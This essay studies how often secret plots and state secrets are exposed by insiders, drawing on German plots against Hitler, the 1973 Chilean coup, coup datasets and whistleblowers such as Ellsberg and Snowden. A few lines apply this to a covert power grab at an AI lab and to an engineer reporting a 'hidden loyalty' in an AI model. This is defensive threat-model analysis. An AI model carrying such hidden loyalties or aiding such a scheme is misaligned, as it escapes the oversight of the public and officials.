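German officers and civilians plotted against Hitler for almost six years without anyone giving their central plan to the Gestapo. In September 1938 a group around Hans Oster, of military intelligence, and Franz Halder, the chief of the army general staff, planned to arrest Hitler if he ordered an attack on Czechoslovakia. The Munich agreement then gave him part of the country without a war, so the plotters had no occasion to act. In March 1943 Henning von Tresckow's group put a bomb on Hitler's plane, but it failed to explode. On 20 July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, but Hitler survived, and the attempt to take over Berlin collapsed that night.

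Several people whom the plotters approached, including Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, refused to join but kept the secret. Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the army's reserve forces in Germany, knew in general terms that his subordinates were plotting, but he stayed silent and waited to see who would win. When he learned that Hitler was alive, he had Stauffenberg and three others shot within hours, probably in part to stop them from revealing what he had known. The regime executed him anyway the following March.

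The plotters had close calls. In November 1939 Hitler raged to the army's commander about defeatism among the generals. Halder, wrongly concluding that Hitler had discovered a new coup plan, had the papers burned. Machiavelli described the same kind of panic among Julius Caesar's assassins, who nearly attacked on the spot when they saw Caesar in a long conversation with one of the conspirators. The Gestapo arrested two people near the centre of the German plot. It caught Oster's colleague Hans von Dohnanyi in April 1943 and the socialist Julius Leber in early July 1944, after Leber had met members of a communist group that it had infiltrated. Neither arrest led it to Stauffenberg's plan in time to stop him.

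Going by the numerical example, someone should have informed on the plot against Hitler, since his government could reward an informer generously and would kill anyone it caught. But the plotters recruited mainly among relatives, old friends and fellow officers, and many of them thought that Hitler was leading Germany into crime and ruin. Informing would have sent people they had known for decades to the gallows. A general who had listened to the plotters in 1942 and kept quiet was also guilty of concealment, so if he informed in 1944 he would have had to explain two years of silence. The plotters were also lucky that the Gestapo was slow to follow up some of its leads.

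Much of what historians know about these motives comes from Gestapo interrogations and the memoirs of survivors, who had reason to stress their principles. Prisoners had reason to hide how many other people knew, so more people may have heard about the plot and stayed silent than the records show.

### The Chilean sailors

In 1973 senior officers of the Chilean navy, including Admiral José Toribio Merino, were planning to overthrow the elected left-wing president, Salvador Allende. Many of their sailors supported him. *Agosto 1973* (Monsálvez Araneda, 2004) describes how these sailors heard officers talk about a coup and began to organise across ships and shore bases. They expected to receive orders for the coup and wanted to stop it first. They were insiders, but the plotters had not recruited them, so their warnings were not betrayals in the strict sense.

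At a meeting in a restaurant in Valparaíso, most of them voted to take over the ships only once a coup had begun. A minority around Sergeant Juan Cárdenas wanted to seize the fleet before then, and Cárdenas looked for political support. He and several others told Oscar Guillermo Garretón, the leader of a small party in the governing coalition, what the officers were planning. On 3 August they met Carlos Altamirano, the head of the Socialist Party, and Miguel Enríquez, who led a revolutionary group outside the government. Enríquez encouraged them. Garretón thought the plan to seize the fleet was madness, and Altamirano doubted they had enough men to lock up the officers and take the ships to sea.

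Naval intelligence had already identified some of the sailors. It arrested Cárdenas at 3 a.m. on 6 August, and the navy soon held more than two hundred sailors and civilians on suspicion of sedition and mutiny. Merino, a leader of the coup plot, was the naval judge responsible for the case in Valparaíso, so he was in charge of prosecuting the people who had tried to expose the plot. The prisoners and their lawyers said that interrogators had tortured them to make them incriminate Altamirano and Enríquez. The navy's commander, who had lost most of his authority to Merino, assured the defence minister that this could not be true. Allende declined to comment on a case under investigation, but promised to punish any torturers and also anyone who had made false accusations. The armed forces overthrew him on 11 September, 39 days after the meeting with Altamirano.

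The details of the sailors' plan come largely from the navy's own case file, and statements prisoners made under alleged torture are poor evidence. The warning is better supported, because Altamirano later confirmed that the sailors had told him about the officers' coup. An earlier warning is more doubtful. El Ciudadano's *Remembering Sergeant Juan Cárdenas Villablanca* reports Cárdenas's claim that he had told a previous defence minister about the preparations in January or February 1973, but his interviewer doubted this detail.

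The sailors had useful information, but they gave it to politicians who had no troops, and the president could no longer rely on his own navy. They also mixed their warning with a plan to seize warships, which made it easy for the officers to present them as the mutineers. After the arrests, any other sailor with information had good reason to keep quiet. Machiavelli described a similar effect in Florence. Its ruler, the Duke of Athens, had an informer put to death to show that he trusted the citizens, which discouraged other informers and encouraged plots against him.

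### When betrayal becomes likely

| Case | Who knew | Who talked, and to whom | How long before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1605 | Thirteen plotters and a few others | An unknown writer, to Lord Monteagle | 10 days | Searchers found the gunpowder |
| Iran, 1980 | About 1,100 participants, most with few details | Disputed: a pilot to a cleric, or plotters to Paris | Less than a day | Guards stopped it at the air base |
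| Turkey, 2016 | The plotters and pilots they called in | Major O.K., to MİT | Less than 13 hours | The plotters started early and lost |
| Germany, 1938–44 | A wide circle of officers and civilians | Nobody who knew the central plan | No warning | The bomb exploded, but the coup failed |
| Chile, 1973 | Senior officers, and sailors who overheard them | Sailors, to party leaders | 39 days | The navy arrested the sailors, and the coup succeeded |

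Broad recruitment makes betrayal more likely, but the number of plotters alone is a poor predictor. A group of thirteen was exposed ten days before it planned to act, while an Iranian plot of about 1,100 people kept its essential details secret until the last day because its leaders informed only a small group and checked people before approaching them. Aldemir, by contrast, assumed without checking that a man with past links to Gülen's movement was still loyal, and in a few sentences told him enough to alarm the whole general staff.

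Delay raises the risk of betrayal because it gives each member more time to change his mind and the police more time to find one of them by accident. It can also force plotters to recruit again, as Catesby's group did while it waited for Parliament. Yet the known warnings in England, Iran and Turkey came when action was close. A nervous member can put off his decision until he has a date and a job to do, and before then he has little to report beyond talk. Part of this pattern may come from the choice of cases, because a plot betrayed after its first meeting rarely becomes famous. Bani-Sadr claimed that Iran had uncovered six plots in the four months before Nojeh, and CIA's *Iran*, an American intelligence assessment, could not confirm how many of them had been serious.

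An informer also needs a government that can protect him and has reason to reward him. The English Crown gave Monteagle land and a pension. O.K. lost his post under an emergency decree, but the government reinstated him, and MİT hired him to protect and reward him. The Chilean sailors had no such protector. An engineer at an AI lab who went to the government would need to find an official who understood the evidence and was not part of the scheme.

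Germany is the clearest warning against relying on rewards alone, since a powerful government had every reason to pay for information and still did not get it. Weak conviction seems to have mattered more. O.K. had drifted away from Gülen's movement two years earlier and was shocked by the talk of blood, whereas many of the German plotters thought they were saving their country. But people mostly judge a plotter's conviction after they know whether he talked, so they can easily assume that he talked because he had doubts or kept silent because he believed. A forecaster would need some sign of conviction beforehand, such as how the leaders chose their helpers, or whether earlier recruits had quit when they learned what the work was for.

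## What coup records show about how many plots are exposed

To estimate how often somebody exposes a plot in time, a forecaster needs a list of as many plots as researchers can find, not just a few famous ones. The longest list is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, compiled at the University of Illinois. Version 2.2.2, released in February 2026, contains 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. In 472 of them the plotters succeeded, in 408 they acted and failed, and in 281 somebody stopped them before they could act.

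### How the Cline Center classifies a coup

The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), a statement on the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, summarises the definitions in the project's codebook. A coup is an organised effort to remove a national government's executive suddenly and irregularly, or to displace the authority of the highest levels of any branch of government. An event must meet five criteria: somebody initiated it, the target has real control over national policy, the threat to the target's power is credible, the means are illegal or irregular, and the effort is organised, which rules out a crowd acting on impulse.

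The people who start a coup don't need to hold office. The codebook includes a type called a "dissident coup", which is started by a small group of discontented people, who may be former officials, religious leaders, business owners or other civilians. A power grab at an AI lab would therefore fit the definition, although other researchers might call an attack from outside the government an insurgency.

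| Category | Definition | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful coup | The plotters seize or remove the target's authority | 472 | 41% |
| Attempted coup | The plotters act against the target and fail | 408 | 35% |
| Coup conspiracy | Somebody thwarts the plan before the plotters act | 281 | 24% |

Plotters launched 880 of these coups, and 54 percent of those succeeded. An attempt can be hard to tell from a conspiracy, because plotters may take some steps before anyone stops them. In 2024, for example, the Cline Center reclassified an event in Brazil from an attempt to a conspiracy.

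The 24 percent can't be treated as the share of plots that were exposed, because the list is missing many plots and may include some that never existed. It also puts coups that began after a warning in the same category as coups that took everyone by surprise.

### Plots missing from the list

The quiet arrest of a few officers may not make international news the way a president's removal does. The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, compiles another coup dataset. In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, Marshall and Marshall (2016) write that they are confident their list of successful coups is complete. They call their coverage of failed attempts good and their coverage of plots more questionable.

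The share of thwarted plots in the Cline Center's coup records has risen largely because its researchers looked harder. In December 2022 the Center listed 188 thwarted plots, which it calls conspiracies, among 975 events, or 19 percent. A later version, covering events to the end of 2023, had 205 among 1,000, and the current one has 281 among 1,161, or 24 percent. The number of conspiracies has grown by half since 2022, while the number of successful coups has grown by 7 percent. Most of the new entries are older events. Of the latest 161 additions, 113 came from checking other researchers' lists, and 66 of those were events that two political scientists, Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, had considered and discarded.

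Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023), in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, examined a small part of the record much more closely: Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia between 1949 and 1968, when coups were most common in the Middle East. Syria had a reputation for constant coups, while scholars often praised the two monarchies for avoiding them. The researchers compiled their list without consulting existing datasets. They searched newspapers in Arabic and English, and read memoirs, specialist histories and declassified files from the CIA and the British Foreign Office.

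They found 62 events, of which 40 were plots or rumours of plots that never went into action.

| Plots and rumours, 1949–1968 | Cline Center | Center for Systemic Peace | Ben Hammou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Jordan | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | 40 |

Each of the 13 successful coups they found was already in at least one earlier dataset. The two older datasets, by contrast, included only plots reported in the New York Times or in Keesing's, a digest of world news. Those two publications had missed 15 of the 21 plots and rumours in Jordan and Saudi Arabia. In May 1955, for instance, the Saudi authorities uncovered a plan by Egyptian-trained officers to kill members of the royal family and set up a republic. The plotters were tried and executed, but the Western press never mentioned the plot.

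For these three countries, the Cline Center recorded 11 successful coups, 6 failed coups and 6 thwarted plots, so about a quarter of its events were thwarted plots. In the new list by Ben Hammou and colleagues, plots and rumours make up 40 of 62 events, or 65 percent. That is too high to use as an exposure share, because the list includes unverified rumours and plots that the plotters themselves abandoned. If half of the 40 were false, the share would still be 20 out of 42, or 48 percent. If all 40 were real but the plotters abandoned half of them without anyone finding out, it would be 20 out of 62, or 32 percent.

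These were three undemocratic countries in an unusually turbulent period, so their numbers may not apply elsewhere. The gaps in the record could be smaller in countries with a freer press, or larger in countries that Western editors were less interested in than the Middle East.

Plots missing from coup records can make the share of plots exposed look too high or too low, as two Jordanian plots of September 1951 show. After King Abdullah was assassinated that July, rival groups wanted different princes to succeed him. Colonel Ali Abu Nuwar and other officers planned to fetch Prince Talal from Switzerland and put him on the throne by force. Talal became king without their help, and Abu Nuwar described the plan in memoirs published in 1990. Prince Nayef and the commander of the palace guard were meanwhile planning to seize the palace, but their plot was discovered and the commander lost his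 post.

None of the earlier datasets includes either plot. Adding Nayef's plot, which somebody exposed, would raise the share of plots exposed, while adding Abu Nuwar's would lower it if nobody outside his group knew of the plot at the time. The definition of a conspiracy has also varied. The Cline Center's *What Do We Call What Happened on January 6th?* (2021) defines conspiracies as coups that never get past the planning stage, which could include abandoned ones, but the 2022 statement requires somebody to have thwarted the plan.

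Researchers who look more closely probably find more plots like Nayef's than like Abu Nuwar's, because police files and diplomatic cables mostly describe plots that a government had already discovered. If a few colonels discuss a coup and then decide against it, historians will learn of it only if one of the colonels talks or writes about it. Historians can't use archives to find unexposed plots in the way that the auditors who replaced Arthur Andersen found unexposed frauds, so the number of such plots remains mostly a guess.

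### Plots that governments invented

A ruler can remove rivals by accusing them of plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein did this in Iraq in 1979 to purge competitors within the ruling Ba'ath party. In Turkey, courts convicted more than 300 officers over the alleged Sledgehammer plot. Ben Hammou and colleagues note that observers seriously doubted both accusations and saw them as excuses to strengthen the people in power. Invented plots make exposure look more common than it is because they enter the record as conspiracies that the authorities stopped in time.

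The Center for Systemic Peace tries to deal with this by separating "discovered" plots from "alleged" ones. In their codebook, Marshall and Marshall describe discovered plots as thwarted plots that government officials reported. Alleged plots are ones that officials announced, usually with a less formal legal process, and Marshall and Marshall warn that authorities often use these allegations to justify repressing opposition leaders.

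This helps, but both kinds depend on what officials say. A formal trial is also weak evidence where the government controls the courts. Hundreds of people were convicted in the Sledgehammer case, so a researcher who relied on legal procedure might well have classified it as discovered.

The Cline Center requires each event to have at least two sources and to involve a credible threat. These rules should exclude the least plausible invented plots, but two newspapers may be repeating the same official announcement.

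A government's actions after the arrests may be better evidence that a plot was real. When the Saudi authorities uncovered a plot by air force officers in November 1962, King Saud grounded the whole air force and had the batteries taken out of the royal guard's tanks. A ruler is unlikely to disable his own guard's tanks because of a plot he has made up. Arresting a rival is weaker evidence because it does the ruler much less harm.

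Some accusations are partly true. In August 1968 the Syrian government accused Ahmad Suwaydani of leading a failed coup, and he later spent nearly 25 years in prison. The notes on this case in Colpus, a dataset introduced in Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, give reasons to doubt that the attempt took place: the reports came late and from a single Lebanese newspaper. Ben Hammou and colleagues found earlier reports in several regional papers, including one of fighting between army units in Aleppo, and concluded that there had been a real attempt. But some sources suggest that Suwaydani had already fled to Lebanon when it happened, so the government may have used a real coup attempt to punish a man who did not lead it.

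### Who exposed the plot, and when

A thwarted plot, even a genuine one, is evidence of insiders talking only if one of them exposed it. Police may instead have discovered it by tapping a telephone, following a foreign agent or finding a list of names while arresting someone for another reason. An undercover officer who joins a plot and reports it never intended to keep the secret, so his report doesn't show how often real participants talk.

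The main datasets do not separate these cases. For each event, Marshall and Marshall record the country, date, outcome, leader, number of deaths and whether a successful coup badly damaged the political system, but not how the government found out. The Cline Center describes its data as covering the outcome, the type of people who initiated the coup and the fate of the deposed leader. Colpus covers only coups that were launched, so it leaves out plots stopped earlier.

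A researcher could fill part of this gap by reading the sources for the 281 conspiracies and noting who exposed each one. The Cline Center publishes a 365-page document listing its sources for every event. Even so, many cases would probably remain unclear, as Iran's Nojeh plot does.

Until someone does this work, forecasters have to assume what share of the 281 thwarted plots insiders exposed. If it was half, insiders stopped 12 percent of all recorded events before launch. If it was three quarters, they stopped 18 percent.

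Insiders may also have exposed plots that the Cline Center lists as attempts. Major O.K. warned of Turkey's 2016 coup, but the Cline Center counts it as an attempt because the plotters still acted. If a quarter of the 408 failed attempts had also leaked, the share of events exposed before launch would rise from 24 to 33 percent. Some successful coups leaked too, as Chile's did in 1973.

Early leaks also affect the 54 percent success rate of launched coups, because that rate includes coups the government knew were coming. If a quarter of the failed attempts (102) leaked beforehand and none of the successful ones did, then plots kept secret until launch succeeded 61 percent of the time.

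### How much the estimate could change

The effect of missing and invented plots is easy to calculate if the number of launched coups stays at 880, which is reasonable because researchers rarely miss those. The share of plots thwarted before launch is then:

share thwarted = real thwarted plots ÷ (real thwarted plots + 880 + plots abandoned without exposure)

| Assumption | Real thwarted plots | Abandoned without exposure | Share thwarted |
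|---|---|---|---|
| The record is accurate | 281 | 0 | 24% |
| Governments invented half of the recorded plots | about 140 | 0 | 14% |
| The true number is double the recorded number | 562 | 0 | 39% |
| The true number is double, and plotters quietly abandoned 600 more | 562 | 600 | 28% |
| The record is as incomplete everywhere as in the three Middle Eastern countries (40 plots for every 6 recorded) | about 1,870 | 0 | 68% |

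Doubling the number of thwarted plots doesn't double the share, because each extra plot also adds to the total. The last row is an extreme case, which assumes that all 40 of the Middle Eastern plots and rumours were real and thwarted, and that the rest of the world's records are just as poor.

There is better evidence that coup records miss real plots than that they include invented ones. Ben Hammou and colleagues counted the missing plots in three countries, while the evidence for inventions consists of individual cases. This suggests that the true share of plots that are thwarted is above 24 percent. Plots that nobody exposed and nobody remembers would lower the share, and there could be very many of them if every angry conversation between officers counts as a plot. For plots serious enough to have a plan and recruits, a reasonable guess is that about one in three is thwarted. The estimate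 for corporate fraud is the same but rests on much stronger evidence, and for coup plots neither 15 nor 60 percent would be surprising. The share exposed by insiders would be lower, unless many of the failed attempts had leaked first.

### Few cases from established democracies

The United States, home to most of the frontier labs, hardly appears in these records. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported in 2021 that the Cline Center's database had only two American entries, the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and a 1948 conspiracy by Communist Party members to overthrow the government. The centre was considering adding a third, the 1996 killing of an Arkansas family by white supremacists who wanted their own nation. None of these resembles a secret project inside a large company, and two or three cases are too few to calculate how often plots are exposed.

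The rate could be higher or lower in a democracy. An insider there can go to a newspaper, a court or an opposition politician as well as the police, which should make exposure easier. But a dictator who fears a coup may watch his officers more closely than a democratic government watches its companies, and officials who have never faced a coup may not believe a warning.

A coup attempt may also be hard to recognise. On 8 January 2021, two days after crowds stormed the Capitol on live television, the Cline Center could confirm only three of its five criteria for a coup. It was still unsure whether the attackers had organised in advance, and whether they wanted to change who governed or only to disrupt proceedings. It settled both questions by 27 January, after studying court documents, videos and first-hand accounts. In December 2022, drawing on sworn testimony to Congress, it added that President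 Trump's part made the event an attempted auto-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally takes over the powers of another branch of government. An engineer reporting a hidden loyalty in an AI model would be asking officials to make a similar judgement about the plotters' intentions before anyone had acted, and probably with much less evidence.

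## How long state secrets lasted before Ellsberg, Snowden and others disclosed them

The main difference between betraying a coup and leaking a state secret is whom the person can turn to. A coup plotter's recruit can warn the government, because the government is the target. An official who learns that the government itself is deceiving the public or breaking the law has to turn to legislators, journalists, judges or the public, because his own superiors ordered the conduct.

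Leakers also tend to know less about the scheme than people who betray coups. Most had no part in planning the policy they exposed and came across it through their work, sometimes years after it began. Mark Klein, a telephone technician, learned of American internet surveillance after noticing a new locked room at AT&T. Nobody explained the program to him, and it had no launch date by which he had to decide whether to disclose it. By contrast, Major O.K. learned of the Turkish coup from a man who was trying to recruit him.

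A single figure for how long a secret lasted, such as "seven years", combines several delays. Four dates matter in each case below: when the conduct began, when an insider first objected, when the public first learned of it, and when the disclosure first changed the conduct or prompted an official investigation.

### Ellsberg from 1964 to 1971

Daniel Ellsberg's first full day at the Pentagon was 4 August 1964. That morning a courier brought him urgent cables from Captain John Herrick, who commanded two destroyers off North Vietnam and believed that enemy boats were firing torpedoes at them in the dark. *Excerpt from Ellsberg's Memoir, Secrets* describes two hours of such messages before Herrick wrote, at about 2 p.m., that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. He recommended a complete review before any further action. President Johnson ordered air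 strikes anyway and announced them on television that night.

Johnson and his defense secretary told the public that the attack was unprovoked, that the evidence was unequivocal and that they wanted no wider war. Within a day or two Ellsberg knew none of this was true. The United States had been running secret raids on the North Vietnamese coast, and later that month Ellsberg carried the plans for new raids from office to office for senior officials to sign. Johnson was also threatening North Vietnam with a wider war through a Canadian diplomat. On 7 August Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which let the president use force in Southeast Asia. The vote was 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate.

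Ellsberg could have proved that officials were hiding the raids and overstating the evidence, but not that the attack never happened. That afternoon he thought, like everyone he spoke to, that there had probably been an attack, and he became certain only years later that there hadn't been one.

According to Ellsberg's notes to *Chapter 1* of the memoir, someone in uniform at the Pentagon did speak up at the time, calling Senator Wayne Morse to tell him that the administration was leaving out facts. Morse raised the matter in a closed committee session, but he had no documents, and only one other senator voted with him against the resolution.

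Ellsberg wrote in Common Dreams (2011) that releasing the papers in his safe "didn't even occur to me" that August. He was a committed cold warrior whose greatest ambition was to advise powerful officials, according to UMass Amherst, and in early 1965 he collected damaging material on the Viet Cong to help the White House justify bombing. Two years in Vietnam convinced him that the war was a stalemate, and by 1969 he considered it a crime.

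On 27 February 1968 Ellsberg read a secret request from the generals for 206,000 more troops, and the next day he showed it to Senator Robert Kennedy. Somebody else gave the figure to the New York Times, which printed it on 10 March, 12 days after the request. Ellsberg recalls in *Secrets* that Congress was shocked because the public had never heard a real figure, even though the generals had made similar requests before. President Johnson had not yet decided on the request, and after the leak he could no longer send the troops openly without enormous opposition. Ellsberg concluded that the president's ability to escalate had always depended on officials keeping quiet.

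On 1 October 1969 he began copying a 7,000-page secret history of the war, later known as the Pentagon Papers, from his safe at the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military. He wanted a senator to release it, because senators could hold hearings and question witnesses under oath. Over the next 17 months he approached several:

- William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was enthusiastic when he took the first papers in November 1969. He asked the Defense Department for an official copy several times without success. His aide feared that publishing the papers without permission could cost the whole Senate its access to secret material, and by December 1970 Fulbright was asking whether it was not "only history".
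- Gaylord Nelson dismissed every unusual tactic Ellsberg raised, so Ellsberg never offered him the papers.
- George McGovern, who was running for president, agreed to read them into the Senate record, then telephoned a week later to say he could not. He had asked Nelson for advice.
- Charles Mathias wanted documents about the current president, Richard Nixon. Ellsberg gave him some, but Mathias had not used them two months later.

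McGovern and Mathias each read Ellsberg the passage of the Constitution that protects senators from being questioned about what they say in the Senate. Disclosing the papers there would have carried little legal risk, but the political risk stopped them.

Ellsberg was also responsible for part of the delay. At the end of 1969 he thought the papers would have little effect, because they stopped in March 1968 and Nixon had persuaded people that he had a new policy. Secrecy was also weak in those months. By early 1970 the FBI knew that Ellsberg might have copied secret documents and given them to senators. It approached his former wife and her lawyer, who declined to talk, but it did not interview Ellsberg or seize his copies.

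On 2 March 1971 Ellsberg told Neil Sheehan of the New York Times about the papers. Ellsberg later wrote that he gave the newspaper a copy, but ProPublica reports that Sheehan, in an account released after his death, insisted Ellsberg never "gave" him the papers. According to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan secretly copied them that month after promising not to. Sheehan and a colleague then spent three months in a New York hotel preparing the story, the colleague recalled in American Heritage (2021). The first instalment appeared on 13 June 1971.

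The New York Times published the Pentagon Papers 82 months after the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Ellsberg began copying them after the first 62 months and spent the next 17 mainly looking for a senator to release them. The newspaper spent the last three preparing its story.

Publication had no clear effect on the war. Congress had already repealed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution that January, and American troops stayed in Vietnam until 1973. But the White House committed crimes to discredit Ellsberg, including a burglary at his psychiatrist's office, which contributed to Nixon's resignation in 1974. Ellsberg believed that Nixon's fall was crucial to ending the war. If he was right, the president's reaction to the leak did more to end the war than the leaked information did.

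In a Guardian interview half a century after publication, republished by Portside, Ellsberg said his "one regret" was not releasing the documents much earlier. He wrote in Common Dreams that Morse had told him the resolution would never have left committee if Ellsberg had supplied his evidence in 1964. Morse was the war's fiercest opponent in the Senate and was guessing with hindsight, and a committee facing an apparent attack on American ships might have approved the resolution anyway. But the leak of the troop request supports Ellsberg's more general point that documents matter most while a decision is still open.

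### The bombing of Cambodia

In March 1969 Nixon began bombing Cambodia in secret. Less than two months later, in May, William Beecher reported it on the front page of the New York Times. (Ellsberg's memoir misdates the story to March.) The Pentagon denied it, and Ellsberg recalls that the press, Congress and the public then let the matter drop. The bombing continued, with false reports of the targets to deceive Congress. The story did prompt the White House to have the FBI tap the telephones of officials and journalists in search of leakers.

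The secret bombing of Cambodia lasted 14 months and involved 3,695 attacks by B-52 bombers, according to American Heritage. Nixon's claim that the United States had stayed out of Cambodia drew attention only in July 1973, when Hal Knight, a retired Air Force major, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions. Knight had supervised radar crews in South Vietnam. The VVA Veteran, a veterans' magazine, dates the first reports of his account to 14 July. The committee's hearings, published as *Bombing in Cambodia* (1973), opened two days later.

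Beecher had been right, but the Pentagon could dismiss an anonymous report. Knight described what he had done himself, and the senators could demand the records. The committee then released a secret memorandum from November 1969. According to TIME's *The World*, it showed that Melvin Laird, the defense secretary at the time, had approved false reporting, which he had spent weeks denying he ordered. By the summer of 1973, the Watergate scandal had also made Congress much readier to believe that Nixon had lied.

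A similar complaint had brought faster results the year before. A sergeant wrote to his senator about false reports on air raids over North Vietnam, and the Air Force recalled General John Lavelle. Correll (2006) writes that only the letter exposed the raids, and that the Air Force counted 28 unauthorised ones. But drawing partly on documents that stayed secret until 2015, an NDU Press article (2026) argues that Lavelle neither broke the rules nor falsified reports. An insider who sees one part of an operation can therefore report it honestly without knowing who was responsible.

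### NSA surveillance from 2001 to 2013

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect some Americans' communications without the usual court warrants. William Binney, a senior NSA mathematician, retired with two colleagues at the end of that month and later said they had left because of the programme. They complained to a congressional staff member, who could not stop it.

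In March 2004 the Justice Department's leaders refused to certify that the programme was legal. Bush renewed it without their certification, then agreed to changes when several of them prepared to resign. The objectors got the programme changed but did not tell the public it existed.

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who by his own account knew few details, contacted Eric Lichtblau of the New York Times that spring. According to HuffPost, Lichtblau and his colleague James Risen reported the story for several months before officials persuaded the paper's editors to drop it shortly before the November presidential election. An internal memo from the NSA (2015), which became public a decade later, confirms that the White House sent national security adviser Condoleezza Rice and NSA director Michael Hayden to talk to the newspaper in October 2004.

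The story appeared on 16 December 2005. Risen and Lichtblau (2005) explained in *Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts* that the newspaper had delayed publication for a year to do more reporting after hearing the government's security concerns. Journalists at the paper told NPR (2005) that much of the research was finished before the election and that the two reporters had pressed for earlier publication. Some colleagues thought the editors were too cautious but sincere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Question Timing of Surveillance Story*.

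Risen had meanwhile described the programme in a book due out in January 2006, and the editors would have looked weak if the book had broken the story first. The paper had held the story for a year, and the book gave it a reason to stop waiting. That explanation is more plausible than a Republican senator's accusation that the paper timed the article to sell the book. Either way, Americans voted in 2004 without information that the paper already had.

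The article described eavesdropping on up to 500 people in the United States at a time, in the passage quoted by The Pulitzer Prizes. Mark Klein, who had worked for AT&T for more than 20 years, had evidence of surveillance on a much larger scale. In a declaration published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, he stated that in January 2003 he saw a new, nearly finished room at an AT&T building in San Francisco and a workman who seemed to be working on its door lock. According to PBS, he discovered by accident what was happening to the company's internet traffic.

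Klein took his documents to the foundation on 20 January 2006, three years after that visit and five weeks after the newspaper story. Cohn recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that he arrived unannounced. Klein also approached the Los Angeles Times, which did not publish. He blamed government pressure, but the editor said his staff could not work out what the documents showed.

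In July 2006, with Klein's evidence, the foundation's lawsuit against AT&T survived attempts by the company and the government to have it dismissed. The government put the eavesdropping under a secret court's supervision in January 2007. In 2008 Congress passed a law that gave telephone companies immunity, which ended the lawsuit. The same law also ordered the review that was published as the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the Presidents Surveillance Program 2009* (2009).

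Much of the surveillance continued. In May 2006 USA Today had reported that the NSA was collecting the telephone records of tens of millions of Americans, but officials would not confirm it and some of the companies denied taking part. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the collection was unlawful, and Congress ended it in its existing form the next month. The collection had lasted more than 13 years, two of them after Snowden's disclosure.

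### Disclosures that took weeks

Katharine Gun was a translator at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. On 31 January 2003 an NSA official sent her agency an email asking for help spying on United Nations delegations before a possible vote on war with Iraq. Gun printed the email and passed it through a friend to a journalist, and the Observer published it on 2 March, 30 days after the NSA sent it. Her leak may have hardened some delegations against the United States and Britain, but the two countries abandoned the vote and invaded anyway on 20 March.

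Joseph Darby, a military policeman at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, found pictures of guards abusing prisoners on discs that another soldier had given him. By his account, he hesitated for about three weeks. In January 2004 he reported the abuse through an authorised channel by giving the pictures to Army criminal investigators, who opened a case within a day. The public saw the pictures only in late April, when CBS broadcast them after a two-week delay that the country's top general had requested.

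In a phone call on 25 July 2019, President Donald Trump asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent, while the White House was holding back military aid to Ukraine. An official who listened to the call reported it to a White House lawyer the same day. Another official, who had not heard the call but had talked to people who knew about it, filed a complaint with the intelligence agencies' inspector general on 12 August, 18 days after the call. The administration at first kept the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the intelligence committees on 9 September that it existed. Trump released the aid two days later.

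| Case | Conduct began | First known objection inside | First public disclosure | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonkin Gulf deception | August 1964 | August 1964, call to Morse | June 1971 | None clear on the war |
| Bombing of Cambodia | March 1969 | Unknown | May 1969, confirmed July 1973 | July 1973, Senate hearings |
| NSA surveillance | October 2001 | October 2001, staff left | December 2005, with more in 2006 and 2013 | 2006, lawsuits; January 2007, court supervision |
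| Spying on UN delegations | January 2003 | Within days, by Gun | March 2003 | None clear |
| Abu Ghraib | Late 2003 | Late 2003, complaints to officers | April 2004 | January 2004, criminal investigation |
| Ukraine call | July 2019 | The same day | September 2019 | September 2019, release of aid |

In two of the slow cases, outsiders knew long before the public did. Fulbright had many of the Pentagon Papers for 19 months before they were published, and the New York Times held the surveillance story for 14 months after Rice and Hayden's visit. Both disclosures to outsiders count as exposure, so a forecaster who assumes exposure leads straight to opposition will be too optimistic.

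### What documents added

Documents made denial much harder. A Pentagon spokesman could deny Beecher's story, but nobody could plausibly deny the Verizon order after the Guardian printed it. The Red Cross had complained to the military about abuse at Abu Ghraib before Darby came forward, but its confidential reports never had as much effect as the photographs.

Snowden's leaks also helped people challenge surveillance in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to another NSA programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the agency had intercepted their communications. Four months later the leaked Verizon order gave the company's customers the proof that those plaintiffs had lacked. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of those customers, brought the case that led to the 2015 ruling.

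A large set of documents can reveal a pattern, but only to someone who reads enough of it. When Fulbright asked for a single revelation that would attract wide attention, Ellsberg told him that the papers' force came from the repeated deception they showed, and that he might need to read a thousand pages to feel it. Gun's email fitted on one page, but some American broadcasters still suspected a forgery after a member of the Observer's staff changed its American spellings to British ones.

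Knight and the Ukraine complainant succeeded without handing over the crucial records; each told investigators what to look for. Under pressure, the White House published its own record of the Ukraine call, which closely matched the complaint. Testimony can therefore be enough if the person who receives it can get the evidence. An engineer at an AI lab who could not safely copy a model's training data might do better to tell an official with the power to seize it than to tell a reporter.

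### What happened to the leakers

Prosecutors brought twelve charges against Ellsberg that carried up to 115 years in prison. A judge dismissed them in 1973 because of government misconduct. Britain charged Gun under the Official Secrets Act, then dropped the case when it reached court. The FBI searched Tamm's home, but prosecutors never charged him. Snowden faces charges under the Espionage Act and lives in Russia.

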